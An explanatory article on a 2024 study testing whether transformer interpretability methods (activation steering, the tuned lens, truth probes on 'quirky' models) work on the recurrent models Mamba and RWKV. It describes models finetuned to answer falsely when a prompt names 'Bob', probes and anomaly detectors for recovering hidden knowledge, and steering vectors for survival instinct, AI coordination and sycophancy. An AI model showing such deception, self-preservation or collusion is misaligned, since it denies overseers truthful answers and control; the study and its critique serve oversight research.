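# "Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?": the 2024 study by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose

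## What the study asked and which models it compared

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers developed most of its methods for language models on the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. By the end of 2023, two newer architectures, Mamba and RWKV, matched transformers of equal size on standard tests. Both are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older family that carries information through a text differently from transformers. "Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" examines whether the existing methods would still work if designs like these replaced the transformer.

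Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV and found that the methods largely work without modification. The researchers worked at EleutherAI, a research group that releases and studies open language models. Belrose, who conceived the project, had co-written two of the three earlier papers whose findings the team tried to reproduce. For those two, the team ran lightly modified versions of the original code. This makes the new results easy to compare with the old ones, but it also means the study was not an independent check of those two methods.

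All three methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). CAA steers a model by adding to its activations the average difference between those on examples with some behaviour and those on examples without it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, describes the tuned lens, a set of maps, one per layer, trained to turn intermediate activations into predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose finetuned "quirky" models to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob", then used probes to recover the correct answers from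 the activations.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. To test whether the activations distinguish true statements from false ones, the researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, records an activation vector v for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·v + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the score also separates statements that were not in the training set, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because, as Belrose and colleagues note, a probe can rely on features that have nothing to do with the model's own performance.

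### The residual stream and the recurrent state

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector. Every layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. If r is the vector as it enters a layer and F is the layer's computation, the vector that leaves is

r + F(r)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each possible next token. Layers only add to the stream, so each layer's contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An experimenter can add a vector in the same way, as CAA does. The tuned lens and the quirky-model probes only read the stream.

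Each token has its own residual stream, so the model also needs a way to move information between tokens, and transformers use attention for this. For every token so far, an attention layer stores a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the content they draw, so the store grows with every token. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. Processing each new token takes time proportional to the length of the text before it, and training takes time proportional to the square of the text's length.

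A recurrent layer keeps a recurrent state, which Paulo and colleagues call the compressed state. This is a block of numbers whose size stays fixed however long the text becomes. Everything the layer passes on about earlier tokens has to fit into it, and Gu and Dao argue that a recurrent model's performance is limited by how well it compresses that information. A modern recurrent language model also has a residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer at one token, while the state carries information from token to token within one layer.

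Paulo and colleagues expected contrastive activation addition (CAA) to work on RNNs without adapting it to the architecture, because these RNNs also have a residual stream to which steering vectors can be added. They also expected the RNN's state to offer a second place to intervene, and guessed that its compression might make RNNs easier to steer than transformers.

The update rule for the state is short. For Mamba, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, give it in essentially this form:

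hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ the state after that token and yₜ the output. A sets how much of the old state survives, B how much of the new input enters, and C how the state feeds into the output, while D lets some of the input pass straight through. Take a state that is a single number, starting at 0, with A fixed at 0.5 and B at 1. The inputs 4, 2 and 6 then produce these states:

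h₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4

h₂ = 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4

h₃ = 0.5 × 4 + 6 = 8

The first input contributes 1 to the final 8, the second contributes 1 and the third contributes 6. Compressing the inputs into one number loses this breakdown. Inputs of 0, 0 and 8 would have produced the same state.

Computed like this, each step has to wait for the one before it, and that wait made older RNNs slow to train. But steps two and three can merge into one. Substituting the second line into the third gives

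h₃ = 0.5 × (0.5h₁ + 2) + 6 = 0.25h₁ + 7

so the merged step is "multiply by 0.25, add 7", and with h₁ = 4 the answer is again 8. The merged step has the same form as the two that went into it, and working it out requires no knowledge of h₁. One processor can therefore merge steps two and three while another merges steps four and five. The grouping makes no difference to the result as long as the order stays the same, which is what mathematicians mean by associativity.

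*Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (Martin and Cundy, 2017) turned this property into a training method. Its algorithm processes a text of T tokens on p processors in time roughly proportional to T/p + log p, whereas step-by-step computation takes time proportional to T. On sequences of 65,536 tokens, it made existing linear RNNs up to nine times faster. The method requires each update to be linear in the state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most popular of the older RNNs, passes its state through a non-linear function at every token, so its steps cannot be combined in this way. Models with a linear recurrence get their non-linearity from the parts of the network between one recurrent layer and the next.

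### Mamba and RWKV

Unlike earlier models of its type, Mamba makes A, B and C depend on the current input, a property that Gu and Dao call selectivity. In the example above, if the third token set A to 0, the state would become 6 and retain nothing from earlier tokens. If it set A to 1 and B to 0, the state would stay at 4 and the third token would have no effect on it. A, B and C never depend on the state, so the steps can still be merged.

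Gu and Dao used a copying task to test how much selectivity matters. The network has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A simple network scored 18.3 per cent with fixed parameters and 97.0 per cent with input-dependent ones.

A Mamba layer first projects the residual-stream vector into two wider vectors. One goes through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and then through a non-linear function. It then enters the selective state-space model, which is the recurrence just described, run in parallel on every channel (entry of the vector). The other vector acts as a gate that scales the result. A final projection returns the product to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream. According to Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, the convolution and the state-space model are the only two places where one token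 can affect a later one. Both use information from earlier tokens, so a Mamba block has two state tensors (arrays of numbers), as Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) specify in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the conference version of the study.

RWKV, which Peng, Alcaide and colleagues introduced in *RWKV* (2023), splits each layer into two modules. Time mixing replaces attention and moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Channel mixing plays a role similar to the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. However, both RWKV modules also blend in some of the previous token's input. In version 4, time mixing averages the values of all tokens so far, separately for each channel, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. The state this requires is a vector.

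Version 5 has a matrix-valued state. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, divide the channels into heads and give each head a matrix S with the update

Sₜ = diag(w)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

where k and v are the key and value of the current token, written as rows, and w is a list of decay rates between 0 and 1. This is the same multiply-and-add rule as before, except that w stays fixed after training, whereas Mamba's A changes with the input. The product kᵀv multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value, so the state is much larger than a vector. A layer 4,096 channels wide with 64 heads would hold 64 matrices of 64 by 64, or 262,144 numbers. An ordinary attention layer of the same width, storing one key and one value per token, reaches that total after 32 tokens and keeps growing.

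Paulo and colleagues define an RNN by its memory and time requirements, not by these equations. They count any model that processes text from left to right and, when generating, uses a fixed amount of memory and takes time proportional to the text's length. They therefore excluded StripedHyena 7B, another alternative to the transformer available at the time. Together AI's model card *StripedHyena-Hessian-7B (SH 7B)* describes it as a hybrid that includes attention, and the attention layers make its memory use grow with the text.

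### The models and how well each pair is matched

The study compares its recurrent models with the transformers BTLM-3b-8k, from the chip company Cerebras and its partner OpenTensor; Llama-2-7b-chat, from Meta; and Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI and others. In the models' names, a number followed by "m" or "b" gives the approximate size in millions or billions of parameters.

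| Experiment | Recurrent model | Transformer | Same pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, about 3b | Mamba 2.8b-slimpj | BTLM-3b-8k | Yes, SlimPajama |
| Steering, 7b | RWKV-v5 7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | No |
| Tuned lens | Mamba and RWKV-v4, several sizes | Pythia, several sizes | Yes, the Pile |
| Quirky models | Mamba 2.8b-slimpj | BTLM-3b-8k | Yes, SlimPajama |

Two models can differ in their activations because they learned from different text. Mamba 2.8b-slimpj and BTLM are well matched in this respect, since both were trained on SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated collection made up mostly of web pages. Dey, Soboleva and colleagues (2023), in *BTLM-3B-8K*, trained their transformer on 627 billion tokens. Together AI's *Mamba-3B-SlimPJ* (2023) reports 604 billion tokens for the Mamba model, which has 2.77 billion parameters to BTLM's 2.65 billion. Mamba averaged 53.3 over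 ten benchmarks and BTLM 53.1, so a gap between them in an interpretability experiment is unlikely to come from one model being more capable.

The two models are still not an exact match, because they split text into tokens differently and BTLM's training passages ran up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Mamba. For the steering experiment, Paulo and colleagues finetuned both on the same chat dataset, OpenHermes 2.5.

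The 7b models are much less closely matched. Peng and colleagues' *Eagle and Finch* reports that RWKV-v5 7b was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens from a public multilingual corpus, and Llama 2 7b on 2 trillion tokens of data that Meta has not disclosed. For the chat versions, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose finetuned RWKV on OpenHermes but used Meta's ready-made chat version of Llama. If one model is easier to steer, architecture is only one of several possible reasons.

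All the models in the tuned-lens experiments were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Gu and Dao note that Mamba, Pythia and RWKV-v4 also share a tokenizer and a training length of about 300 billion tokens, although RWKV trained on shorter passages (1,024 tokens against 2,048). Gu and Dao also measured each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on held-out text from the Pile. Mamba 1.4b reached 6.80, Pythia 1.4b 7.51 and RWKV 1.5b 7.70. The study's main tuned-lens comparison uses these model sizes, so the three models it compares already differ at their final layer, even without a lens.

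Mamba is the only recurrent architecture in all three experiments, but the Mamba model in the tuned lens experiment was trained on different text from the one in the other two. The steering experiment uses RWKV version 5, and the tuned lens experiment uses version 4. The quirky-model experiment does not include RWKV, and its only recurrent models are finetuned copies of a single pretrained network, Mamba 2.8b-slimpj.

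## Reading predictions and hidden knowledge from the residual stream

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model normally gives a prediction only after its last layer. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, extracts one from any layer by treating the residual stream at that point as if it were already finished. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, the model's final scores for the possible next tokens (its logits) are

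LayerNorm[h + outputs of all remaining layers] W_U

LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. W_U, the unembedding matrix, turns the result into one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens leaves out the remaining layers:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W_U

The formula applies whether the layers contain attention or a recurrence, as long as they add their outputs to a running sum without normalising the sum itself. Mamba, RWKV and nearly all recent transformers meet this condition because they use pre-norm residual blocks, each of which normalises only its own copy of the vector. The 2017 transformer instead normalised the sum after every block, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the lens makes sense for that design.

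The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores its prediction in the same format as the last layer, but this is often false. Belrose and colleagues found that for two transformers, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the average probability that the lens and the model gave each token. At most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the gap between probability distributions that is zero only when they match.

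The tuned lens corrects the format first:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens has a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. In an invented model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", the last layer stores the evidence for "yes" in the first coordinate and the evidence for "no" in the second, and W_U passes both numbers through unchanged. A final vector of (3, 1) becomes (1, −1) after LayerNorm, and softmax gives "yes" a probability of 0.88. If an earlier layer has reached the same guess but stores the coordinates in reverse order, as (1, 3), the logit lens gives "yes" only 0.12. A matrix A that swaps the coordinates restores (3, 1), so the tuned lens gives 0.88. If the later layers add roughly the same amount whatever the text, the vector b can supply it.

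Belrose and colleagues fit A and b by minimising the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, with the model's weights frozen. They used this target instead of the actual next token so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything the model has not learned.

The usual score for such predictions is perplexity. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability given to the token that came next, and for a whole text it is the geometric mean of those values. Spreading the probability evenly over k tokens gives a perplexity of k. If the next token in the example is "yes", the tuned lens has a perplexity of about 1.1 and the logit lens about 8.4.

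### Lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on a slice of the Pile's validation set. In both recurrent architectures, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

Mamba differed from the other models in its early layers, where both lenses tend to return the token the model has just read. Under the logit lens, its perplexity in those layers is far higher than RWKV's, but the two are similar in later layers. The preprint's appendix compares tuned lenses across model sizes, and at every size Mamba's lens has higher perplexity than Pythia's and RWKV's at the same fraction of the network's depth. Mamba 1.4b's final predictions on the Pile are better than those of its two counterparts, so its higher lens perplexity reflects how early a lens can extract the prediction.

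Paulo and colleagues attribute the logit lens's high perplexity in Mamba's early layers to tied embeddings. Mamba uses one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, while the Pythia and RWKV models use separate matrices. Before the first layer, the residual stream of a tied model is the input token's vector. The logit lens compares it with every token's vector, and the closest match is usually the input token itself. The lens therefore gives the actual next token little probability, which raises its perplexity. The tuned lens could in principle learn a map that avoids this, but in the study's example from Mamba 130m, it also returns input tokens in the early layers.

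The main text presents this explanation as fact, but the appendix more accurately presents it as a hypothesis. The team did not test it by training a Mamba model with untied embeddings or a Pythia model with tied ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports such a comparison for a transformer, OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the model's final prediction was about 9.2 bits with tied embeddings and 7.0 bits with untied ones, and the gap narrowed over the following layers. The paper proposes that training shapes the shared matrix mainly for scoring outputs, which leaves the early layers with input vectors suited to another purpose. This result makes the explanation for Mamba more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of Mamba's shortfall comes from tying and how much from the rest of its architecture.

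Early predictions need careful reading in transformers too. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the tuned lens's top prediction in early layers is usually one of the ten most common tokens, and that rarer tokens that fit the context replace these deeper in the network. The paper interprets the early predictions as statistical guesses by the model. However, a lens trained to match the final distribution would also predict common tokens wherever h holds little information it can use, so some of the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

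Even when a lens has low perplexity, the model may not use the information the lens finds. Belrose and colleagues tested this on transformers by searching for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, then erasing each one from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Paulo and colleagues report no such test for Mamba or RWKV. Their lenses also read only the residual stream; a lens fitted to the recurrent state followed in 2026.

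### Eliciting latent knowledge

The quirky-model experiment tests whether a probe can tell from a model's activations if a statement is true, even when the model's answer about it is false. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. People who supervise a capable model can check only some of its answers. The model might get the rest wrong, perhaps because it has learned to imitate graders who make mistakes, while its activations still represent the truth. A probe trained on questions people can check could then recover the right answers to the rest, if it generalizes.

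With quirky models, experimenters can test this on questions whose answers they know. In the addition task, the prompt gives a sum and asks whether it is correct. Bob makes the mistake of adding one to the first digit of the true result. Given "21 + 34 = 65", the finetuned model should answer "False" if the prompt names Alice and "True" if it names Bob. Each task has a systematic error like this, so the model has to learn a rule rather than answer at random.

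Paulo and colleagues finetuned one copy of Mamba 2.8b-slimpj and one copy of BTLM, a transformer with the same pretraining data, for each of eleven tasks. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each dataset and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In the arithmetic tasks, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. To pass, a probe has to handle both harder questions and a model that has learned to answer falsely.

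The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose the probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks the true statement higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

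*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that probes on late layers sometimes follow the model's output instead of the truth, so the choice of layer matters. Paulo and colleagues use Mallen and Belrose's rule for choosing it, which doesn't require the true answers to Bob's questions. The rule picks the earliest layer whose AUROC on the training type of question exceeds 0.5 by at least 95 per cent as much as the best layer's does. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88.

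The probes differ in how they choose the weights. Difference-in-means uses the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also accounts for how the activations vary around the two averages. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and contrastive representation clustering (CRC) learn largely without labels, using contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question, one with "True" appended and one with "False". CCS trains a probe so that its probabilities for the two copies add up to one, and CRC finds the direction along which the copies differ most.

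The table gives the averages over the eleven tasks from the preprint's appendix. The truth columns show how well each probe separates true from false statements among Bob's hard questions. The anomaly columns report results for a separate detector, explained below.

| Probe | Truth, Mamba | Truth, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
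| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LDA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 | – | – |
| CRC, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 | – | – |

Two of these numbers differ from the summary table in the study's main text. In the summary, the transformer's score for logistic regression on contrast pairs is 0.52, which is the appendix entry for the squaring task alone; the appendix average is 0.71. Mamba's LDA anomaly score is 0.82 in the summary but 0.79 in the appendix. The averages of the eleven task scores match the appendix in both cases. Both errors remain in the 2025 conference version. The first matters more because it makes Mamba appear to lead by 0.24 on logistic regression, when the real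 difference is 0.05.

Mamba's lead is also small with the other probes. For difference-in-means, it comes almost entirely from SciQ, a dataset of science questions, where Mamba scores 0.91 and BTLM 0.67. Without SciQ, their averages are 0.77 and 0.76. The results support the conclusion that the probes work about equally well on the two architectures, but with one finetuned model per task and no error bars, they are too weak to show that Mamba's knowledge is easier to read.

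The CCS result is discouraging for both architectures. Training CCS on every available question, including those nobody can check, lowered its score to 0.54, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from the extra questions. Mallen and Belrose had found a similar drop in transformers.

### Where the models actually answered falsely

On some tasks the models were hardly lying, so the average of 0.78 is only partly evidence that a probe can recover the truth when a model lies. Two rows in the appendix, "LM on AH" and "LM on BH", show how much the models lied on each task. Paulo and colleagues don't define these labels, but in the quirky-model paper AH and BH stand for Alice's hard and Bob's hard questions. Mallen and Belrose treat the model's own AUROC on Alice's hard questions as a measure of its capability, which implies that they score its output against the true answers.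 Bob's row makes sense only if it is scored the same way, because a value of 0.21 against Bob's labels would mean that finetuning had taught the model the opposite of what it was supposed to learn.

The next table sets these output scores beside those of the difference-in-means probe on Bob's hard questions.

| Task | Mamba output, Alice | Mamba output, Bob | Mamba probe, Bob | BTLM output, Alice | BTLM output, Bob | BTLM probe, Bob |
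|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
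| SciQ | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Language inference | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The output falls clearly below 0.5 only on the authors, addition and subtraction tasks, where the model systematically favors false statements. These tasks provide the best evidence in the experiment. Across the three, Mamba's output averages 0.24 and the probe averages 0.74; for BTLM, the averages are 0.27 and 0.72. Someone who knew that the model was favoring false statements could do about as well by reversing its answers, which would turn Mamba's 0.21 on subtraction into 0.79. But the probe gets its result without any information about when the model favors false statements.

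The probe also beats the output on multiplication, hemisphere (a geography task) and sentiment, where finetuning made the answers less accurate but not systematically false. On capitals, neither model learned Bob's error, and the output beats the probe. Mallen and Belrose had the same trouble with this task. The language-inference scores also provide little evidence about hidden knowledge, because the output is as accurate for Bob as for Alice.

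On modular addition and squaring, every probe scored between 0.46 and 0.55 for both models, which is near chance. The probes probably failed on modular addition because the models can barely do it, since even in Alice's contexts their output scores at most 0.59. On squaring, the method itself failed. Mamba's output scores 0.77 on Alice's hard questions and BTLM's scores 0.76, so the models have some ability that probes trained on easy squares did not detect in Bob's contexts.

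### Detecting unusual activations

The anomaly detector has a more modest aim, which is to flag answers that may be untrustworthy without working out the right ones. For each question, Paulo and colleagues collected the probe's output at every layer into one vector x. They fitted a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new vector lies from it by its Mahalanobis distance:

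d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single layer, the distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. If the probe's output averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 3.5 has a distance of 3. With many layers, the covariance matrix also accounts for which outputs usually move together. If two neighbouring layers nearly always agree, a question on which they disagree gets a large distance even when neither output is unusual by itself.

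The team scored the detector by how well this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Mamba did slightly worse than BTLM with every probe, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82 against BTLM's 0.81 to 0.85.

The detector can score highly even when the model's answers are no less accurate than usual. BTLM's output on language inference was as accurate for Bob as for Alice, yet with three of the six probes the detector separated the two contexts almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 or above. On modular addition, it scored 0.87 to 0.98 for Mamba, whose output was equally poor in both contexts. The detector may be responding to the change of name, or to some other effect of the finetuning on how the model processes Bob's prompts. In practice, such a detector would flag answers that are no less truthful than usual.

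### How far the probes can be trusted

Mallen and Belrose also tried probes with random weights, using Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of the scale should count as true. A slight majority of these random probes tended to favour the truth in Bob's contexts. A score somewhat above 0.5 on Bob's questions is therefore weak evidence that training the probe found a special representation of truth. Paulo and colleagues' tables include no random baseline for Mamba, which makes its scores of 0.7 and above harder to judge.

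A more basic limit is that the test assumes the model is truthful wherever people can check it. Mallen and Belrose point out that a model might instead answer all questions using some process that only happens to match the truth on checkable ones. A probe trained on the checkable questions could learn to track that process, and would then fail on the questions people can't check, where they need it. The quirky models can't rule this out, because their finetuning rewards true answers in Alice's contexts on both easy and hard questions.

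Later work, such as *Split Personality Training* (2026), cites the transformer result as evidence that models hold knowledge they do not output. That paper trains a second persona inside the model to report on this knowledge, rather than using an external probe.

Mallen and Belrose tested whether the directions their probes found affect a transformer's answers. They reflected each activation's component along the probe's weight vector about its mean, then let the model continue. Doing this with the difference-in-means direction changed the answers considerably more than with the directions found by logistic regression or LDA, although the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probe generalises best. Contrastive activation addition also uses a difference between mean activations.

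## Steering through activations and through the recurrent state

### How contrastive activation addition works

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) starts with pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two possible answers, marked (A) and (B), and differ only in the letter at the end. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. One question about corrigibility, a willingness to be changed or corrected, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) giving consent and (B) withholding it.

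Paulo and colleagues took their pairs from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. These cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal. At each layer, the team recorded the residual stream at the answer letter and computed a steering vector for each behaviour:

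v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

To steer the model, they added m·v to the residual stream. The multiplier m usually lay between −3 and 3, with positive values meant to strengthen the behaviour and negative values to weaken it.

In an invented model, the residual stream has three coordinates: the first depends on the topic of the question, the second on the answer letter and the third on the behaviour. In the first pair, A is the answer that shows the behaviour, and in the second pair it is B. The differences are

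(5, 1, 2) − (5, −1, 0) = (0, 2, 2)

(1, −1, 3) − (1, 1, −1) = (0, −2, 4)

and their average is v = (0, 0, 3). The topic cancels within each pair, and the letter cancels between the pairs. A multiplier of 2 then turns an activation of (4, 1, 1) into (4, 1, 7), and a multiplier of −1 turns it into (4, 1, −2). In a real model there are thousands of coordinates without such tidy meanings, and the cancellation is only approximate.

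The effect of steering is the change in the probability that the model gives the answer showing the behaviour.

### What happened in the four models

CAA worked on both RNNs without modification, as Paulo and colleagues had expected. Their second hypothesis, that RNNs would be easier to steer than transformers, did not hold.

In all four models, steering worked best in the middle layers. Among the models of about 3 billion parameters, steering shifted probability by at most 0.15 in Mamba, on survival instinct, and 0.2 in the transformer BTLM, on hallucination. Mamba's response was somewhat smaller than BTLM's for many behaviours, and steering had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. At 7 billion parameters, steering had a smaller effect on RWKV-v5 than on Llama 2. However, positive and negative vectors had consistent effects across layers in RWKV-v5, whereas in Llama 2 a larger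 multiplier did not always produce a larger effect.

The weak result for sycophancy probably has little to do with recurrence. In the original CAA experiments, positive steering also failed on Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.69 without steering and 0.62 with a multiplier of +1. Even after finetuning on sycophantic answers, the model chose them in only 44 per cent of test questions. Steering did work for refusal, where a multiplier of +1 raised the probability from 0.74 to 0.89 and −1 lowered it to 0.42. But BTLM, which is also a transformer, barely responded to refusal steering, so the weak results for refusal may come from the size of the models or their chat training.

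### Is the comparison fair?

Paulo and colleagues report results from the layer with the highest probability of the behaviour for each positive multiplier, and from the layer with the lowest for each negative one. This inflates the effects. If a vector did nothing and the measured shifts at 32 independent layers varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest would still average about 0.04. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring layers behave alike, but it tends to grow with the number of layers. Mamba 2.8b has 64, about twice as many as most transformers of its size, so the procedure probably favours Mamba. This makes the finding that Mamba did not show larger effects than the transformers more convincing.

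With this procedure, the points on a curve of effect against multiplier can also come from different layers, so the curve may not describe any single intervention. The original experiments avoided this by using the same layer for every behaviour (layer 13 in the 7B model). The preprint's appendix does plot each layer separately.

A second difference is that the original experiments scaled the vectors for all behaviours to the same length, while Paulo and colleagues left them unscaled. They did so because activations differ greatly in size between models, so vectors of equal length would not have equal effects. This choice is reasonable because a multiplier of 1 then moves an activation by the average gap between the two kinds of answer in every model. But that gap may be a large fraction of a typical activation in one model and a small fraction in another, so a weaker response at the same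 multiplier could reflect a smaller change relative to the activation's size.

Differences in chat training also complicate the 7b comparison, since Meta had used human feedback to make Llama-2-chat safer. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not adjust for how much of the behaviour a model already shows, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the multiplier. A model that already refuses with probability 0.95, for example, can gain only another 0.05. RWKV's smaller effect may therefore partly reflect how it behaved before steering.

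Averages over a whole dataset also don't show how much the effect of steering varies between questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied CAA to 40 datasets and measured its effect on each question separately. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the desired answer was A or B, even though the team had balanced the letters when computing the vectors. Corrigibility, one of the seven behaviours in the RNN study, was among the easier behaviours to steer, but the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B.

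Tan and colleagues also found that datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B tended to be easy in Qwen 1.5 14B too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That fits the shared failure on sycophancy, and it makes seven datasets a weak basis for ranking architectures. The two headline figures, 0.15 and 0.2, come from different behaviours, and Paulo and colleagues give no error bars for them. The experiment shows that CAA also works on Mamba and RWKV, but it gives no sign that either is easier to steer and does not establish that either is harder.

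### Adding the vector to the state

State steering, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, applies the same subtraction to the recurrent state:

v_state = (mean state with the behaviour) − (mean state without it)

An edit to the residual stream changes one token's vector, so CAA repeats it at every token the model generates. The recurrence carries an edit to the state forward by itself. If the normal update is hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and an experimenter adds δ to hₜ₋₁, the next state is

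A(hₜ₋₁ + δ) + Bxₜ = hₜ + Aδ

If A is constant, an edit δ to the recurrent state becomes Aⁿδ after n tokens. A decay factor of 0.98 per token leaves about 36 per cent of the edit after 50 tokens, and a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.5 per cent. In RWKV-v5, decay rates differ between channels, so the edit lasts much longer in some than in others. In Mamba, a single token can erase most of the edit, and an edit to the convolution state always disappears within a few tokens.

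This calculation assumes that the later inputs stay fixed. In practice, the edit changes which words the model generates, and those words become its next inputs. A model that has begun a story in French may well continue in French after the edit's direct effect has faded.

Steering the state changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering the state and the residual stream together did slightly better than steering either alone, but the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Mamba responded irregularly on survival instinct, where steering both did slightly worse. Paulo and colleagues suggest that activation steering already influences the state, so editing the state directly adds less. This is plausible, since every later layer takes the altered residual stream as input and writes part of it into its own state. The team did not measure how far activation steering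 moves the state, or whether it moves it in the same direction as the state vector.

Part of the shortfall may come from measuring the effect in probabilities. Suppose two independent edits each add 1 to an answer's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the answer starts at a probability of 0.80, either edit alone raises it to about 0.92, and both together raise it to 0.97. The joint gain of 0.17 is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains of 0.12, even though neither edit interferes with the other. If the starting probability were low, the joint gain would exceed the sum, so this effect could explain the pattern for all seven behaviours only if none of them started low. Tan and colleagues measured steering by the difference between the two answers' logits, which avoids the problem.

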